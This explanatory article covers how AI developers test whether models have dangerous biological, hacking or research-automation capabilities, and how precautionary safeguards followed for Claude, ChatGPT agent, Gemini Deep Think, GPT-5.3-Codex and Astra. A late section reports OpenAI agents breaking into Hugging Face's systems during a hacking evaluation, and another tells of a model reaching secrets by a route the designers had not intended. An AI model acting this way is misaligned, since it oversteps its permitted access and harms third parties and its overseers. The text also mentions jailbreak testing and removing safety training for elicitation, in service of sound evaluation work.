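# Ruling Dangerous AI Capabilities In or Out: Where the Burden of Proof Lies

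## What does it mean to rule a capability in or out?

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer may test whether it could help someone do serious harm. The standard example is whether the model could guide a person with an ordinary science degree through obtaining a dangerous virus and using it as a weapon. The developer can rule the capability out if the model fails at tasks much easier than the real work, because it then very probably lacks the ability. The developer can rule the capability in if a realistic trial shows that the model enables novices to do what they could not do before. Many results support neither conclusion. What happens to the model then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who must supply evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The same test results can lead to strict safeguards under one such rule and ordinary safeguards under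 another.

### Thresholds, uplift and elicitation

Developers attach their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger protection. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets a typical threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic then applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which combines defences against persistent misuse with security meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model. Models below CBRN-3 stay at ASL-2, the company's baseline. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns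 substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

People worry about the risk of an attack, and a capability is only one factor in that risk. Developers still judge models by their capabilities because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues, capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. For example, testers can check whether a model corrects a faulty laboratory procedure, but they cannot easily find out how many people would try to misuse it.

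Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial that measured it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, the weaker model. The company acknowledged that a written plan is far from a weapon, and every participant made critical errors. The uplift figure also depends on the baseline. Anthropic uses what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and a baseline that included newer chatbots would probably show less uplift for the same model.

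Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists the usual techniques: giving the model tools, refining the prompts, building software around it ("scaffolding") and training it further. Without elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that declines to discuss growing a virus may still know how to do it, and an attacker who got past the refusal would have access to that knowledge. Anthropic's policy therefore requires the company to test versions without safety training, and to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's cannot get sufficiently useful results. Versions without safety training do not always score highest, though. On one of the virology tasks described below, the finished, safety-trained models did better than the versions built never to refuse.

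### Two kinds of test and the gap between them

Anthropic divides its evaluations into two broad categories. A rule-out evaluation is designed to show that a model falls below a capability threshold. If the model misses certain performance targets, the company concludes with confidence that it does not yet have the capability. A rule-in evaluation is designed to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It sets a higher bar, requiring the model to perform consistently on tasks that would indicate a concerning capability. Most of the company's tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to carry out because they typically involve uplift trials with people.

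Rule-out and rule-in evaluations differ in what they measure. A rule-out evaluation usually tests an ability that the dangerous task requires but that is far from enough to accomplish it. One of Anthropic's tests, for example, consists of difficult virology questions with images, on which human experts average 22.1%. A model that scored near zero, after serious elicitation, would give an attacker poor guidance. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released at ASL-2, scored above the experts. This didn't show that it could guide a novice through the whole process, because answering virology questions is a small part of making a virus. A high score on such a test removes one reason for thinking the model harmless but proves little else. In a rule-in evaluation, success in a demanding trial is strong evidence of danger, but failure may only mean that the trial was too short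 or too hard, or that it followed the wrong route to a weapon.

Some results neither rule a capability out nor rule it in, as when a model passes an easy test but has not passed a harder one, or nobody has run the harder one. Anthropic set numerical bounds for this middle zone in its long-form virology tasks, which it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. The model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, and has to complete a realistic process for acquiring a pathogen, including designing molecular sequences and laboratory protocols. A score below 50% is under the company's rule-out threshold, a score above 80% is over its rule-in threshold for ASL-3, and a score in between calls for further evaluation.

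Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, which taken alone ruled the capability in, and 0.72 on the other, which left the matter open. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone. Anthropic then weighed these results with the rest of its evidence. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because the trial with people and the probing by outside experts had both shown much smaller gains than for Opus 4. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, while stating that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The cut-offs classify results on a single automated test, but people still have to judge the model as a whole. Anthropic did not rule the capability in for Opus 4 despite one score above the rule-in line, and it classed Sonnet 4 as below the threshold despite two scores above the rule-out line.

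The cut-offs are also more precise than the measurements. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published three months later, reports that the slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 on the first virology task but 0.67 on the second, five points lower than Opus 4. Anthropic regarded small declines like this as normal fluctuation. Opus 4's 0.83 was three points above the rule-in line, so it would be unwise to read much into which side it fell on.

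A developer may be unable to rule a model in or out at one threshold but still be confident that it falls below the next. In 2025 Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, the level it associated with the CBRN-4 threshold. The model scored below the rule-out bar on four of six computational biology tasks aimed at that question. By June 2026 Anthropic was less sure about the higher threshold. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (a threshold it now named CB-1). It judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel ones (CB-2), but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

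### Two ways of being wrong

A model is either above or below a threshold, and the developer classifies it as one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Classed as below the threshold | Classed as above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is in fact below** | Correct: ordinary safeguards suffice | False positive: strict safeguards on a model that does not need them |
| **Model is in fact above** | False negative: a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards | Correct: strict safeguards on a dangerous model |

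The terms "false negative" and "false positive" need fixed definitions because their meanings in statistics depend on the starting hypothesis. If a researcher starts from the hypothesis that a model is harmless and fails to detect a real danger, statistics textbooks call the mistake a false negative. If the researcher starts from the hypothesis that the model is dangerous and wrongly rejects it, textbooks call the same mistake a false positive. To avoid this confusion, "false negative" should always mean classing a model as below a threshold when it is above, and "false positive" the reverse, whatever the starting hypothesis.

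The developer can see which column of the table a model is in, but not which row. A precautionary designation means treating a model as above a threshold because nobody could show that it is below. Such a designation may be correct, so it shouldn't automatically be counted as a false positive. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic described its release of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", which commits the company to a set of safeguards without asserting that the model has those capabilities.

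### Four questions inside one phrase

"Burden of proof" comes from law, where it causes confusion because it has long covered two distinct burdens. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) quoted a treatise that ranks it among the "slipperiest" of legal terms. For AI models, it helps to separate four questions, because the answers can differ within a single policy.

*What holds before there is any evidence?* This is the default. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a new model needs no further testing unless it is notably more capable than the last one the company fully assessed. The main measure was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms; six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered a new assessment. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, and Anthropic released it under the same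 precautionary ASL-3 designation as Opus 4. (Lawyers use the term "rebuttable presumption" for a default that the affected party can overturn with evidence.)

The duty to produce evidence is what lawyers call the burden of production. At Anthropic it falls on the company. One internal team tests the model and writes a report, another team criticises the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide. The company therefore judges its own evidence, which a party in court would not normally do. A law could split the roles by requiring developers to run the tests and hand over the results, and having a regulator decide.

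The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It was the issue in the schooling case, in which Brian Schaffer's parents rejected the place a Maryland school district had offered him and sought the cost of a private school. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court placed the burden on the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, following the ordinary rule that the party asking for a change must justify it. For models that require full testing, Anthropic's 2025 policy puts this burden on whoever claims that the model is safe enough for its current safeguards. If the company cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold,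 it undertakes to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital indefinitely, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof expresses how confident society wants a decision-maker to be and divides the risk of error between the parties. American courts use three standards. In an ordinary dispute over money, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies between them, and the Court chose it for commitment to a mental hospital. The Court reasoned that the lowest standard would put too much of the risk of a mistake on the patient, while psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet the criminal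 standard.

The same consideration applies to AI testing. If a developer had to rule out a capability beyond reasonable doubt with today's indirect tests, it might never succeed for a capable model, and the choice of standard would have settled the outcome before any testing. Anthropic's policy uses words instead of a number: "strong evidence" that the model lacks the skills, and capabilities "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The uplift trial shows how demanding that can be. The company had calculated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the capability out.

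### Where the burden of proof changes the outcome

Suppose that a single test with the virology cut-offs were the only evidence about a model. One developer treats models as dangerous until ruled out, and another treats them as harmless until ruled in. Both would class a model that scores 40% as below the threshold and one that scores 90% as above it. They would disagree only about a model with a score in between, such as 65%. Because they place the burden of persuasion differently, the first developer would apply strict safeguards to that model and the second would not. Arguments about the burden of proof are therefore, in effect, arguments about models in this middle zone.

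The standard of proof determines how many models fall in the middle zone, where the evidence doesn't rule a capability in or out and the burden of proof settles the case. If a score above 80% rules a capability in and a score below 50% rules it out, the middle zone runs from 50% to 80%. Requiring a score below 30% to rule it out would extend the zone down to 30%, so the burden would settle more cases. Better tests narrow the zone because they let people reach a conclusion from the evidence.

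In *Schaffer v. Weast*, the U.S. Supreme Court could treat the burden of proof as a fairly small matter, remarking that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced. An ordinary civil court has a single standard, more likely than not, so the burden decides the outcome only in a tie. A developer with separate standards for ruling a capability out and ruling it in has a wide band between them. Anthropic expected models to spend time in that band, warning in a footnote to its 2025 policy of a possibly "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk.

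## When have developers applied safeguards without proof of danger?

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards, although the company had not concluded that the model needed them. Over the next sixteen months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar decisions, first about biological weapons and then about hacking. The companies described these decisions in similar terms, but the evidence behind them differs considerably. In one case, OpenAI's Astra, further testing settled whether the model needed the safeguards.

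### Claude Opus 4 and the acquisition trial

Anthropic made part of the decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had the test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ordinary safeguards, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whether or not testing had shown a need for them, because it wanted them running before they became essential and expected the first version to need repairs. The test results therefore don't fully explain why Opus 4 got the protections. The results mattered more for whether Anthropic could say that Opus 4 did not need the protections, and for whether the weaker Sonnet 4 needed them too.

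The most direct evidence came from the trial described earlier, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Those who had a Claude model could also use its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering. Everyone could use any software, but the organisers gave no hints about how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps of acquisition.

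The control group, which had only basic internet resources, averaged 25% ± 13%. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, which are approximately the ratios of these averages to the control group's. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic had set two uplift thresholds in advance, 2.8 times and 5 times, but the trial could not have reached the upper one, which marked significant additional risk. People without a model averaged 25%, so even a perfect average of 100% in the other group would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also expressed the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible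 difference was 0.75. With this control group, the trial could rule the capability out or leave the question open, but it could not rule the capability in.

Opus 4 scored only 0.27 below the lower threshold, and Anthropic was right not to rely on that margin, because averages from such small groups are so uncertain. The company had also kept its thresholds about as strict as it would for a more realistic trial, even though a written plan does not reflect hands-on skill, access to materials or the attacker's persistence.

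Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Yet it did poorly on other important parts of the path, and both new models made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic also gathered scores from every training snapshot it had tested, so that it would not miss a dangerous ability just because the final version happened to score badly.

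Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though the people in its uplift trial had used an earlier snapshot, which the company thought was probably less capable than the released version. The trial's figure of 1.70, only a little higher than Sonnet 3.7's, may therefore be too low. Deloitte's specialists also rated Sonnet 4 about level with Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the conclusion. Since 1.70 is far below 2.8, clearing the model before that testing was a reasonable risk, though a developer with a stricter standard of proof would have repeated the trial first.

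The main change for people using Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of completed exchanges, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and exemptions for vetted organisations. To keep the model from being stolen, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. For example, two people have to authorise access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems.

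The classifiers at first covered only biology, and the testing also focused mainly on biology. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further work showed that the model was below the threshold.

### OpenAI and the argument from small steps

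Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and write research reports, as reaching the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High, the lower of two thresholds, if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the product met this definition.

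OpenAI considered its earlier models to be already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was somewhat better. The company argued that a series of improvements could carry a model across the threshold even though each might look minor. Comparing each model only with its predecessor could miss this cumulative change. But OpenAI's argument provides no way to tell which release crosses the line. It would support designating as High almost any model slightly better than one on the cusp, so the choice to begin with the agent, and not with the model before it, was a matter of judgment.

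The agent's scores were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average, which OpenAI put at 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models tested but lower than the median expert, who scored 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none scored above the experts' consensus figure of 80%.

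SecureBio's testers found that the agent improved mainly on tasks where online research helped. They gave it ten very hard biology questions whose answers were buried in the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The agent failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually got wrong. It scored below o3 on two other sets of questions. However, during testing the product had begun to answer after one reasoning step of about 15 seconds instead of a long chain of searches, so those low scores are poor evidence that the agent lacks an ability.

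OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse their requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought that someone with undergraduate biology would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back months. They worried more about a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so the company's statement that it had no definitive evidence looks accurate. A developer that treated models as harmless until dangerous capabilities were ruled in would have released the agent with ordinary safeguards.

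Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the same explanation for gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model inside GPT-5, which sends easier questions to a faster model. By February 2026, when it published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology by default. This follows from the small-steps argument, because if OpenAI could not clear the agent, it could hardly clear a stronger successor with the same tests.

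When OpenAI compares a model with a threshold, it also counts refusals as successes, so that a model cannot seem harmless by declining to answer. This can matter a lot, as when GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a cautious answer to 30% of the tacit-knowledge questions.

### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its decision about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, between OpenAI's two announcements. Its policy has an extra stage before the "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without further protection. The company runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but the company needed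 more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level, which is defined by significant help to a poorly resourced attacker.

Deep Think scored higher than the next best Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark Google DeepMind reported, but the company considers the knowledge they test necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. The model's answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than its predecessors' and, in some domains, more practical. However, they did not consistently get an attacker past every bottleneck.

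The decision rested mainly on the judgment of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help, and how much time the attacker would save. They judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's trial, because the experts were guessing how other people would perform, while Anthropic had graded what its participants produced. However, the experts could consider stages of an attack that a written plan does not test.

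Deep Think had also reached an alert threshold in hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but Google DeepMind recorded that it had not reached the critical level. It had solved only 3 of 13 hard challenges in one set and 4 of 12 in another, and the company considered the hard challenges the most like real attacks. The company acknowledged that the first set alone could not rule out the relevant level, since an attacker might get help with stages that the set leaves out. So an alert under this policy does not automatically lead to a precautionary designation. In both domains the alert led to extra protections and more testing, but the company ruled out the critical level only for hacking, not for CBRN weapons.

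The safeguards on Deep Think included measures to block dangerous answers, limits on each person's use, and monitoring in which human reviewers checked suspicious exchanges and could have accounts suspended. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that these measures addressed the risks the company had identified.

Other companies' safety figures are not always comparable with these. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, reports how often the model complied with harmful requests. The rate was 0.00 for plain requests and at most 0.01 when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use tools, the rate was between 0.08 and 0.10. These rates measure how the finished product behaves, not what it knows, so they cannot rule a capability in or out. A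 developer could use them to argue that its safeguards work, but they don't show whether the model needs those safeguards.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking

In February 2026, OpenAI extended its precautionary approach to hacking by treating a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in this domain for the first time. A model meets the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI had classed two earlier programming models as very capable in hacking but below High. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* predicted that the company's models would cross the threshold soon, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* judged that GPT-5.2-Codex had not yet done so.

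OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into unauthorised access), automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI picked a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one benchmark, and GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked consistency.

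GPT-5.3-Codex met all three thresholds, but its improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven. It matched its predecessor on professional "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. On real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, against 87%. It improved most in simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. (OpenAI counted a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.) In two scenarios, the model also found a route the designers had not intended, through a logging service that exposed secrets.

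According to OpenAI, excelling on all three benchmarks is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. The capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, the second benchmark covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. These are rule-out evaluations, so passing them did not show that the model was dangerous.

Some outside evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was not High in hacking. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tried it on a set of multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench, and it solved none of them. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High in hacking, did better than GPT-5.3-Codex on two of the three groups of Irregular's other challenges, scoring 100% against 86% and 80% against 72%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is rough.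 These results would have made it hard to defend a finding that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but they did not rule that out, and under OpenAI's approach a model gets the safeguards if nobody can rule it out.

In the same document, OpenAI treated doubt about AI self-improvement differently and ruled out High capability, a threshold it sets at the level of a good mid-career research engineer.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex left room for ordinary use because security professionals need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, monitored conversations, and tracked each account's risky behaviour over time. It sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Logged-in users had access to the advanced functions by default, but frequent users of the riskiest ones had to verify their identity. A month later, OpenAI applied mitigations for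 High hacking capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### How Astra went from suspicion to finding

In August 2026 OpenAI reached the same point one threshold higher. A model is Critical in hacking if, with no human help beyond a general goal, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and the preceding few days' test results. The statement contained no scores, and OpenAI described the evaluations as preliminary.

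OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It isolated the systems used for testing, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did when using tools. A White House official told the news site Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plans to delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of such concerns.

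On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In this version, Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

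The expert-led assessments came closer to the definition of Critical. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file in the browser let the model run commands on the computer itself. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. Preliminary results in early August led OpenAI to suspect such abilities, and by September it had working attacks on real software.

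Testers can get this kind of proof for hacking because they can let the model carry out the harmful act in an isolated environment. Tests of biological capability have to stop well short of making a weapon, so developers must rely on plans, exam questions and expert opinion.

The finding still required judgment. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, and OpenAI described successes against a browser, an operating system and V8. It did not explain in the announcement how much the experts had guided the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the claim of a large increase. It reports an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on that benchmark in February. But a model can be Critical under OpenAI's definition and still fail against many targets. When Irregular tested Astra on real systems with no planted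 flaws, Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those at the highest level.

Some of the delay to Astra resulted from a security incident rather than the precautionary designation. OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Although Astra was not involved, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and held back one large training run until 28 August.

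OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company at first limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers, and it added monitoring that could stop the model if it began to act without authorisation. OpenAI had started much of this work in August, before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

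### The designations compared

Six of the seven entries below describe precautionary safeguards. Only the second entry for Astra records a finding that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind made a lesser finding about Deep Think, concluding that it had reached the alert threshold.

| Model | Date | Domain | Developer's wording | Main evidence | Safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
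| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | CBRN weapons, mainly biology | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Uplift of 2.53 times in the planning trial; concerns from expert testers | Classifiers, monitoring, stronger protection against theft | Precautionary |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" | Small gains over models "on the cusp"; expert opinion | OpenAI's safeguards for High biological capability | Precautionary |
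| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | CBRN weapons | "More evaluation needed" | Alert threshold reached; estimates by 15 experts | Blocking of dangerous answers, usage limits, monitoring, account suspension | Precautionary |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7 August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" | Same reasoning as for ChatGPT agent | Same category of safeguards as for ChatGPT agent | Precautionary |
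| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Hacking | "cannot rule out the possibility" | All three canary thresholds met | Refusal training, monitoring, identity checks for some users | Precautionary |
| Astra | 7 August 2026 | Hacking | "cannot rule out Critical capability level" | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Some internal work paused; isolation and monitoring | Precautionary |
| Astra | 1 September 2026 | Hacking | "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | Working attacks using unknown flaws in protected software | Stronger refusals, limited access, monitoring able to stop the model | Finding |

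## Why has it become harder to rule capabilities out?

Tests can rule out dangerous capabilities only while models fail them. In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti argued that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so its developer looks for a harder test. By February 2026, Anthropic had largely run out of harder tests for one of its thresholds, the automation of AI research, and relied heavily on a survey of its own staff.

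### Why passing a test settles so little

Righetti imagined a chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model scores in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions, but it may only be repeating facts that anyone could look up. The executive therefore asks experts for questions that a web search can't answer. The UK's AI Safety Institute had already tried this, and leading models did about as well as biology doctoral students who spent an hour on each question with the internet available. Knowing obscure facts is still different from getting an experiment to work, so the next test is to diagnose laboratory protocols that have gone wrong. When the start-up FutureHouse gave models such problems, they did well below the level of a doctoral researcher, and at this point the executive can release the model. (The comparison may have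 flattered the researchers, who could use tools that the models didn't have.)

If the next model also passes that test, the executive needs a trial in which novices do laboratory work with the model's help. Righetti expected that even a positive result would leave room for credible objections.

An example with invented numbers shows why passing a test proves so little. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain virology test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.7%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35%, which is worrying but far from proof. Now suppose that models in general get better at virology, so that even a harmless one passes 90% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%, so the same test has become nearly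 useless.

The UK institute found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test, while many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. He proposed agreeing in advance on a convincing test, in which novices would each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and half would have only the internet.

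He was largely right about the tests, because by 2025 leading models were outscoring experts on several of them. But he was too pessimistic about the response, at least from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made precautionary designations without waiting for a trial like his.

### How a test gets used up

Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Opus 4 included a small example of a rule-out test that stopped being useful. The task, from the independent AI evaluator METR, was to find duplicate entries in a dataset. Testers scored each attempt with F1, which combines the share of flagged entries that really were duplicates with the share of duplicates the model found. An attempt passed if its F1 score was at least 80%, and Anthropic's rule-out threshold was a 20% pass rate. Opus 4 passed 15 of 46 attempts, or 32.6%, according to the online primer *Claude 4*. Anthropic then stopped treating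 the task as a valid rule-out test.

Opus 4 still failed two-thirds of the time, but a model that succeeds in a third of its attempts doesn't clearly lack the ability, and a user can often try again and keep the best result. The threshold for ruling out a capability therefore has to be low, so models reach it early.

Passing the deduplication task did not bring Opus 4 close to the threshold for automated research. The task belonged to a lower checkpoint, which covered tasks of two to eight hours, while the ASL-4 threshold concerned the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic lost one reason for confidence but still had others. Opus 4 also scored below the threshold of concern on some other tests. On 33 questions about biological weapons, for example, it gave better answers than human experts to 17, and the threshold was 27.

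When a model scores too high on a test for the result to rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can raise the score that counts as dangerous, build a harder task or rely on judgment. Raising the threshold after seeing the model's score is hard to defend, because it weakens the standard of proof just when the standard starts to matter. Harder tasks take longer to build and run, and models may improve enough in the meantime to pass them too.

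### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic fell back on judgment to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic also treats the automation of AI research as an early sign that models could automate dangerous research in other fields.

Benchmark scores no longer made it easy to rule capabilities out. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached the pre-defined thresholds we set for straightforward ASL-4 rule-out", and that the decision, like the one for Opus 4.5, "required careful judgment". On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental software setup. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The company still ruled the capability out, relying mainly on qualitative impressions of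 how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey asked whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Of the 16 respondents, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

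METR criticised this evidence in two reviews. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), dealt with the risk that Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions on its own. METR found very limited evidence of where the model's abilities ended, and doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch an emerging capability. It believed it was still feasible to build tests that set an upper limit on current models' abilities, and recommended doing so.

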